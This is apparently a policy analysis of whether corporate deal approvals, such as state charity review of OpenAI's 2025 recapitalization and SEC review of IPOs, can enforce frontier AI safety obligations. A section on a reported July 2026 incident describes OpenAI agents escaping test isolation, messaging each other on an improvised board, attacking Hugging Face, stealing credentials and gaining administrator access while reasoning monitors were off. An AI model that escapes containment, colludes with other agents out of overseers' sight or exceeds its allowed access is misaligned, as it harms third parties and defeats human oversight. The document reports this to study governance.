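# Using corporate transaction approvals to enforce AI safety obligations

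## What a transaction gate is and which AI safety duties it could enforce

In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reorganized its ownership and control, which it could do only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object. In return, both officials obtained promises, several of them about the safety of OpenAI's models. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the promises made to Delaware, and a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company lists those made to California. Both officials relied on long-standing powers over charities, which applied because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The first American safety law for companies of this kind took effect two months later.

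Many other corporate deals need a government's consent, including selling shares to the public, buying a rival, taking money from a foreign investor and passing a broadcasting licence to a new owner. The public body that reviews the deal can often delay it or ask for changes. A transaction gate is a point where a corporate deal needs a public authority's approval, clearance or non-objection before it can close or stand. Legislators built these gates to protect investors, competition, charitable assets or national security. A newer question is whether they can also make the developers of the most capable AI systems meet safety obligations, which are duties to assess, limit or report serious risks from AI models. These obligations can come from a law, an agreement or a public commitment.

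In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. In a merger, two companies combine or one buys the other. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. OpenAI's recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership and control, turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit in control.

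A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current highest capability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same revenue figure, and both states place the heavier duties on large developers.

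### The six parts of a gate

Any gate can be described by six features: the event that triggers it, the authority that decides, the legal test the authority must apply, what happens if the authority doesn't respond, the conditions it may attach, and the penalty if the company breaks them.

The easiest question to overlook is what happens if the authority does nothing. If the deal can go ahead, the authority has to find staff, build a case and often go to court before a deadline to stop it. If the deal stays frozen, the company has to persuade the authority to approve it.

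The table gives the usual position in US law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share sales. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can clear a deal on the basis of a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties accept security conditions. The example for licences is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and other users of the radio spectrum.

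| Gate | Trigger | Authority | Legal test | If the authority is silent | Possible conditions | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity review | Nonprofit restructures | State attorney general | Charitable purpose and assets | Deal can close; suit can follow | Governance and safety promises | Court order |
| Stock market listing | First public share sale | SEC | Full, accurate disclosure | Filing takes effect after 20 days by default | Further disclosure | Stop order; investor suits |
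| Merger review | Merger above a size threshold | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | Substantial harm to competition | Deal can close after a waiting period | Asset sales; conduct promises | Fines; contempt of court |
| Foreign investment screening | Foreign stake in a US business | CFIUS, then the president | National security risk | Deal can close but stays open to review | Mitigation agreement | Fines; forced sale |
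| Licence transfer | Licence holder changes hands | Licensing agency, such as the FCC | Public interest | Deal cannot close | Service or ownership terms | Fines; loss of licence |

None of the legal tests mentions AI safety. Charity review covered it in OpenAI's case because the nonprofit's founders had written safety into its purpose. As the Delaware Department of Justice explains, OpenAI's mission includes the safe development of artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all humanity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The attorney general's job of protecting the charity's purpose therefore included protecting safety. Charity review gives officials no such authority over a developer that began as an ordinary company.

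The penalty column should also be read with some caution because California's memorandum with OpenAI sets no fine for a breach. It sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge would have to decide the remedy.

### Enforcing a duty, creating a duty, forcing disclosure

A government can use a gate for AI safety in three ways, which are easy to run together.

A transaction gate can enforce a duty that already exists in law. If a developer has failed to publish a safety document that a statute requires, an authority reviewing one of its deals could withhold approval until the developer publishes it. The legislature has already decided what the duty requires, so the gate only adds pressure to comply. In California, the attorney general holds both the approval power, through supervising charities, and the power to enforce the state's AI safety law.

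A transaction gate can create a new duty by agreement, as it did with OpenAI. The memorandum doesn't mention California's AI safety law, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed four weeks earlier. Instead, OpenAI agreed to terms that no AI statute required, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would keep the power to halt a model's release. Such a duty can go further than the law, but it binds only the company that signed, not competitors with equally capable models.

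A transaction gate can also force disclosure. A company seeking approval has to give the approving authority information, and sometimes has to publish it, even when no one expects a refusal. The California Attorney General made his non-objection conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts. US stock market listings work almost entirely through disclosure. The SEC checks whether investors have the truth about a business, and has no mandate to check whether the business is safe. Disclosure alone does not change how anyone trains a model, but it can give another authority the evidence for a case.

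The distinction between these uses matters because an example of one may say little about another. The OpenAI agreement is good evidence that a gate can yield new promises, but almost no evidence that a securities or competition regulator could hold up a deal over a breach of a safety statute that another body enforces.

### What there is to enforce at the end of 2026

California's law has the longest record, at eleven months. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its core duty requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must also publish a transparency report on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*,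 they must report incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours where there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing or non-compliant documents, unlawful statements, unreported incidents and failure to comply with one's own framework, according to Morrison Foerster.

SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold most of the technical expertise, while requiring them to disclose the evidence for it and empowering public bodies to check. The report presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

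Its coverage has already proved narrow. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside SB 53. New York's definitions, which closely follow California's, indicate how serious an incident must be to qualify. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

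New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it close to SB 53. The act will require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that Attorney General Letitia James had set up an enforcement team.

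One section of the New York law connects a safety duty to a deal. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners, and it must renew that statement whenever ownership of the model changes hands. This falls short of a transaction gate, because the state office has no power to refuse the transfer, and the penalty for failing to file is a modest $1,000 a day. It also has an odd consequence for listings. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded one need name only holders of 50 percent or more, so an IPO would shorten the list. (Federal securities rules separately require large holders of public companies to identify themselves.)

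Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries the same $1 million and $3 million maximums, according to Latham & Watkins. Unlike the other two laws, it requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a difference that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights. The audit requirement and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028.

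Congress could override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would do this and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

The European Union's AI Act has by far the largest fines. It places specific duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) summarizes these duties as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and let the European Commission fine providers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up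 to $300 million.

The remaining candidate is companies' own safety frameworks, in which developers explain which capabilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments with no penalty for breaking them. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework now faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and New York will follow in January. But the company still writes the framework and can rewrite it. Under the New York Act, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

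The more specific one of these duties is, the more easily a gate could enforce it. Schuett and colleagues note that rules are easier to enforce than high-level principles but go out of date faster. The state laws contain both. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website or whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. Judging whether the safeguards in that framework are adequate takes technical expertise, in which merger lawyers and securities examiners have little training. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If he is right, much of what a gatekeeper could readily verify for some years will be whether companies have published and filed the required documents.

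### The case for gates and the case against

The argument for gates is that the company wants approval by a certain date. Investors commit money on terms that expire, and demand for new shares can fall, so delay hurts the company much more than the authority. In an ordinary enforcement action, the state must investigate and prove a violation while the company can wait. At a gate, the company has a reason to settle early, even on points where the authority might have lost in court. Delaware's review of OpenAI ran from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025, and during that time OpenAI dropped its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change. Approval conditions can also cover matters that a fine does not address, such as who appoints the directors and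 who can halt a release.

The argument against using a transaction gate is that a deal has no fixed link to when a developer trains or releases a dangerous model. Bankers and lawyers set the date of a share sale or merger, and a developer may train several generations of models between deals. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, about nine months after the two states had cleared OpenAI's recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI to make it change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he called the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the conduct at issue as developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Companies develop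 and test models continually, whether or not they have a deal pending. An authority that wants a gate to govern such conduct has to write its conditions in advance, for models that nobody has yet trained.

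## Charity law: the safety conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which kept control when OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019. The directors of a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. A charity has no shareholders who could sue directors for breaching this duty, so American law makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcing it.

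California's power comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. As the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out, the act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits that incorporated elsewhere but do business in California. Delaware had authority because OpenAI incorporated there.

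OpenAI did not need a permit from either official. It wanted their non-objection because either could have challenged the deal in court, and investors are reluctant to invest billions while a lawsuit is possible.

### From the first plan to the non-objections

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is central to the eventual agreement, predates it. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight committee of the board. According to The Decoder, its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the committee could, along with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

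Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review the following month. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have completely sidelined the nonprofit's board, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the campaigning lawyer Tyler Whitmer. In May 2025 the company retreated to a plan that would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the limits on investors' profits.

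In September 2025, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, quotes them as saying that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this requirement. That mission was the legal basis for the safety terms, so the attorneys general did not need an AI statute.

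OpenAI gave California notice of the revised deal on 10 and 13 October. Rob Bonta's office signed the memorandum dated 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. As the Delaware Department of Justice notes, her office had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her spokesperson said such state intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

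OpenAI got most of what it wanted financially, including the removal of its profit caps. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a promise of more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete argues that the law should have required OpenAI to show that the change served its mission better than the old structure did, and that two elected officials instead made a political choice. Because the officials settled, no court decided whether charity law entitled them to the safety terms.

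The memorandum also seems to reflect bargaining over more than safety. Six of its nine recitals describe OpenAI's ties and benefits to California, and its first paragraph keeps both headquarters there. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

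### What OpenAI promised

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation through a special class of shares, Class N. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the holder of these shares has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the two. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the deal, called this the most important of 20 concessions. The campaign still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial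 improvement on the original plan.

The rule leaves directors more discretion than it may seem to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A director who sincerely believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals could vote for a risky release on mission grounds, without considering the share price. The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security".

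Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI must give the attorney general this contract and any material amendment to it. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers is public, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

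Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, up to and including stopping a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds" would permit the release. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and can loosen them, but doing so would not remove the committee's power to block a release.

According to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. California made those powers somewhat more permanent. The nonprofit must now notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing.

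Several other terms are meant to give the nonprofit some independence from the company it controls:

- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get (paragraph 10).
- The company must supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge (paragraph 13).
- Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board (paragraph 14).
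- Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year (paragraph 18).

Delaware's safety terms are almost the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every substantive promise. The main exceptions were the promises to keep headquarters and charitable assets in California. The documents differ more in form. California has an agreement signed by both sides, in which OpenAI accepts the jurisdiction of a named court, while Delaware issued a statement that it would not object, on condition that OpenAI kept its commitments. Having nearly identical promises in both states is a modest safeguard, because a future attorney general in one state could lose interest without releasing OpenAI from its promises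 to the other.

### Notice without a veto

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't start. The attorney general may also hire experts to review the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense.

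The attorney general gets a warning and a chance to investigate, but no veto. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade the nonprofit not to proceed or to prepare a lawsuit. Because the memorandum sets no fines, small breaches, such as a late annual report, carry no automatic penalty and may never seem worth taking to the San Francisco court named in paragraph 24.

The memorandum also does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general when a safety incident occurs, such as a model escaping. Paragraph 18 provides for "timely information" about OpenAI's operations in connection with the regular meetings, and paragraph 17 requires an annual public report on the mission.

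A stock market listing is not on the paragraph 19 list. This matters because OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for one by July 2026. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Class N share is separate from the nonprofit's ordinary stake, so the nonprofit could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board. The same separation means that OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public without touching anything on the list. Whether California gets notice would depend on the terms, and on the memorandum's wording the likely answers are these:

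| Possible term of an offering | Notice to California? |
|---|---|
| Sale of shares with no say over directors | No |
| Sale of the nonprofit's ordinary shares | No, if it keeps Class N |
| Shareholders gain the power to appoint directors | Yes, because the nonprofit's sole right would end |
| Nonprofit gives up its Class N shares | Probably, as a change of control, a term the memorandum doesn't define |
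| New wording for the company's mission | Yes |
| Less authority for the Safety and Security Committee | Yes, under paragraph 11, but with no fixed notice period |
| Other material changes to the committee's contract | A copy promptly, but not necessarily beforehand |

The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval, under paragraph 7, before it changes its governance guidelines or mission, or creates stock that can vote on directors (with exceptions for some common shares). But mostly the same people would request and grant that approval.

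Campaigners have tried to close the gap before a listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum and evaluate whether the nonprofit's structure protects it from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition has also lobbied the SEC. Not For Private Gain asked more narrowly for OpenAI's first annual report to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will both survive the offering.

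### Whether the committee has used its power

A week after the deal, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026, he testified in the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the restructuring. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback.

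The committee has delayed releases, at least twice by formal request, but is not publicly known to have halted one outright. Kolter's published testimony gives no dates or reasons for the delays, so the formal requests could all have come before October 2025, since the committee already had these powers by then.

OpenAI itself decided on the best-known stoppages of 2026. In August it slowed work on a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the slowdown as a response to early evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face incident. In late September the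 company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) both describe this as OpenAI's decision.

The committee may still have contributed to the decision to shelve the release. If it works mainly by asking awkward questions before a final review, as Kolter's testimony suggests, outsiders would rarely see its influence. But the company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and faced investigation, so it had plenty of reasons to hold back a flawed model even without a promise to two attorneys general. The shelved release is therefore weak evidence that the conditions work.

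### The boards

OpenAI met the paragraph 14 deadline with about six weeks to spare. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He kept his government post, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. (The memorandum asks for a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's published terms don't include the word, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano counts.)

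That makes two independent directors out of eleven. The other nine sit on both boards, including two bank chiefs who joined in July and whose firms are OpenAI customers. Obsolete reports that two former OpenAI employees disagreed about how much this overlap matters. Page Hedley thought it seriously undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because the directors would be firing themselves. Todor Markov thought it was partly offset by the directors' legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

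Markov's point depends on an attorney general who is willing to sue directors, personally or as a board, and able to find out what they decided and why. The memorandum does little to help the attorney general get that evidence. It requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but it doesn't require separate minutes or lawyers. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

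### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of the agreement was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from company disclosures and press reports. From 12 May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

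The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, running code on its production servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took about a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The company later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

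The Safety and Security Committee formally had authority over all this, because its remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But the strongest power in the memorandum, to halt a release, was of little use because OpenAI had not released the models. The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 was also of little use, because it binds directors, and employees made the important decisions about how to test the models, whether to monitor them and when to start again. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of paragraph 8. To prove a breach, California would have to show that directors knew about a safety decision and let money influence it. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

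California's response relied on other powers. Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI in some form by July, as it confirmed to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The office opened a formal investigation after the incident and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office's November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company.

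The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover page, but not the state's charity law. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

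The complaint casts doubt on whether regular meetings would keep the state informed. OpenAI had promised the attorney general timely information about its operations. A year later, by his account, it was answering his subpoenas with public blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported the claim that OpenAI had repeatedly obstructed the investigation; the outlet had asked the company for comment.

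Bonta had good practical reasons to use ordinary consumer and nuisance law. It allows civil penalties, which the memorandum does not, and it doesn't require him to prove a director's state of mind. It also applies to companies that never signed an agreement. Attorneys general without a recapitalization agreement also took up the matter. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a 15-state coalition that demanded answers from the company.

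### The critics' verdicts and OpenAI's answers

Most public assessments of OpenAI's compliance come from its opponents. In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, the campaign Not For Private Gain rated each promise. A rating of "presumed compliant" means the campaign knew of no breach but could not confirm compliance.

| Promise | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Campaign's rating |
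|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit controls the company's board | 2 | 1 | Compliant |
| Only the mission counts on safety | 8 | 6 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Committee has an approval right | 9 | 7 | Presumed compliant |
| Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 | Compliant |
| Company supplies staff and resources | 13 | 11 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Second nonprofit-only director | 14 | 12 | To be determined (since met) |
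| Majority of independent directors | 15 | 13 | Potentially noncompliant |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | To be determined |
| Regular meetings with officials | 18 | 16 | Presumed compliant |
| 21 days' notice of listed changes | 19 | 17 | Presumed compliant |

The campaign's most useful complaint is probably about staffing. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for it full time. In the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and named the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the company. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, which later co-wrote the September assessment, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly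 if the committee could hire staff.

The campaign also noticed a change in OpenAI's written safety policies. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European rules. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and omits, for example, the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI can face penalties for violating the new framework, but that commitment in the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. The memorandum didn't prevent this because it doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular framework.

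*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website published on the anniversary of the deal, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" on nonprofit control but not the intent. It lists business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. It also accuses OpenAI of removing the mention of safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years.

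Some of this deserves less weight. The website treats the memorandum as requiring the nonprofit to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly, but paragraph 13 only obliges the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably requires. If the nonprofit asks for little, neither party breaches the agreement. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated that promise as kept. The memorandum also doesn't protect any safety team inside the company, so dissolving one may be unwise without breaching the agreement.

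The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee differently, as governing safety and security across the whole organization. It credits both attorneys general with strengthening that governance framework and presents Christiano as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. OpenAI has promised to tighten security for its research environments and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. After the Hugging Face incident, it also wrote to Governor Newsom to ask for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. None of this shows what the committee knew before July, which OpenAI could settle by publishing its records.

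### Whether any other developer is within reach

Aguilar and Bracy, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, write that OpenAI's competitors Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have no charitable shareholder controlling their boards. Anthropic comes closest to having one, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but the company set it up as a purpose trust, not a charity. OpenAI therefore appears to be the only leading frontier developer that an attorney general could hold to safety promises under charity law.

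That is unlikely to change. Founders have watched OpenAI spend a year negotiating with two states and then face questions about its charitable duties as it prepares to go public. This gives them an obvious reason to start their next AI developer as a for-profit company.

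## Stock market listings in the United States

For-profit developers still need money, and in 2026 two of them raised it in the largest IPOs on record. SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in November. Neither company could sell shares to the public until its filing with the SEC took effect.

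On paper, this gives the SEC a hold over the companies that charity law misses, although its review covers only what they disclose.

### From confidential draft to first trade

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling shares to the public until its registration statement is in effect. The company files this disclosure document with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks to investors.

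A large company normally starts by submitting a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC, which has accepted such drafts from companies of any size since 2017. This lets the company learn of the staff's objections before competitors see its accounts. Lawyers and accountants in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft and send comments, usually after about four weeks. They might ask how the company calculated a figure or why it left out a lawsuit. The company replies and revises the draft, often several times.

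The company must then publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives pitch the shares to large investors. Once the SEC's staff have no more questions, the company asks the SEC to declare the statement effective on a particular day. The company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, usually agree on the final price that evening, and trading opens the next morning.

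Anthropic's registration statement took effect 170 days after the company announced its confidential draft. Anthropic (2026) announced the draft on 1 June and published the registration statement on 26 October. On 10 November, 15 days after publication, it set a price range and planned to raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The SEC declared the statement effective the next day, and Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83.

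When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the proceeds had risen to $93.5 billion because the underwriters had used an option to buy more shares. Some of the fundraising involved little or no SEC review. Anthropic covered the late increase in size with a supplementary registration that took effect on filing. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale that did not require registration.

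### What the SEC can refuse

A company may sell shares in a reckless business if it accurately discloses how the business is reckless. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes a standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* explains that a company must disclose material information, meaning anything that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy. The company must also describe the main factors that make the investment risky. No SEC disclosure rule deals specifically with the risks of modern AI, so a safety problem must be disclosed only if it falls under these general requirements.

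The SEC's powers to delay or block a listing come from section 8 of the Securities Act and from Rule 461, which covers requests to make a registration statement effective sooner.

| Provision | Effect | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Section 8(a) | Statement takes effect on the 20th day after filing, or sooner if the SEC agrees | For an earlier date: adequate public information, the public interest and investor protection |
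| Section 8(b), refusal order | SEC blocks the statement until the company corrects it | Statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face in a material respect |
| Section 8(d), stop order | SEC suspends the statement, even after sales begin | Statement contains a material untruth or omission |
| Rule 461 | SEC declines to set an earlier date | Examples: inadequate preliminary prospectus; SEC investigation of the company |

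Large companies almost always give up the 20-day default, even though it seems to favour them. Anthropic's cover page postpones effectiveness until the SEC acts or the company files a further amendment, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the same wording. A company that relies on the 20 days must normally put its price in the filing, and the market may move before anyone can buy. Any amendment also restarts the 20 days. Companies prefer to choose the day their registration takes effect, so they need the SEC's cooperation.

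Refusing to speed up a filing is therefore the SEC's most useful form of pressure, and it requires no hearing. But a developer willing to wait could still go public by letting the 20 days run. Several companies, including the travel software firm Navan, did this during the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, when most SEC staff were furloughed and the agency relaxed the pricing requirement. To stop the developer, the SEC would have to issue a refusal order or a stop order, either of which requires a material defect in the disclosure.

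Rule 461 states a general policy of granting requests for an earlier effective date. It lets the SEC refuse while it is investigating the company under the securities laws, but an investigation by California's attorney general under state law would not count. Section 8(a) has the broadest wording. It requires the SEC to consider "the public interest" when it sets an earlier date, which gives the staff some room to object on grounds other than missing facts.

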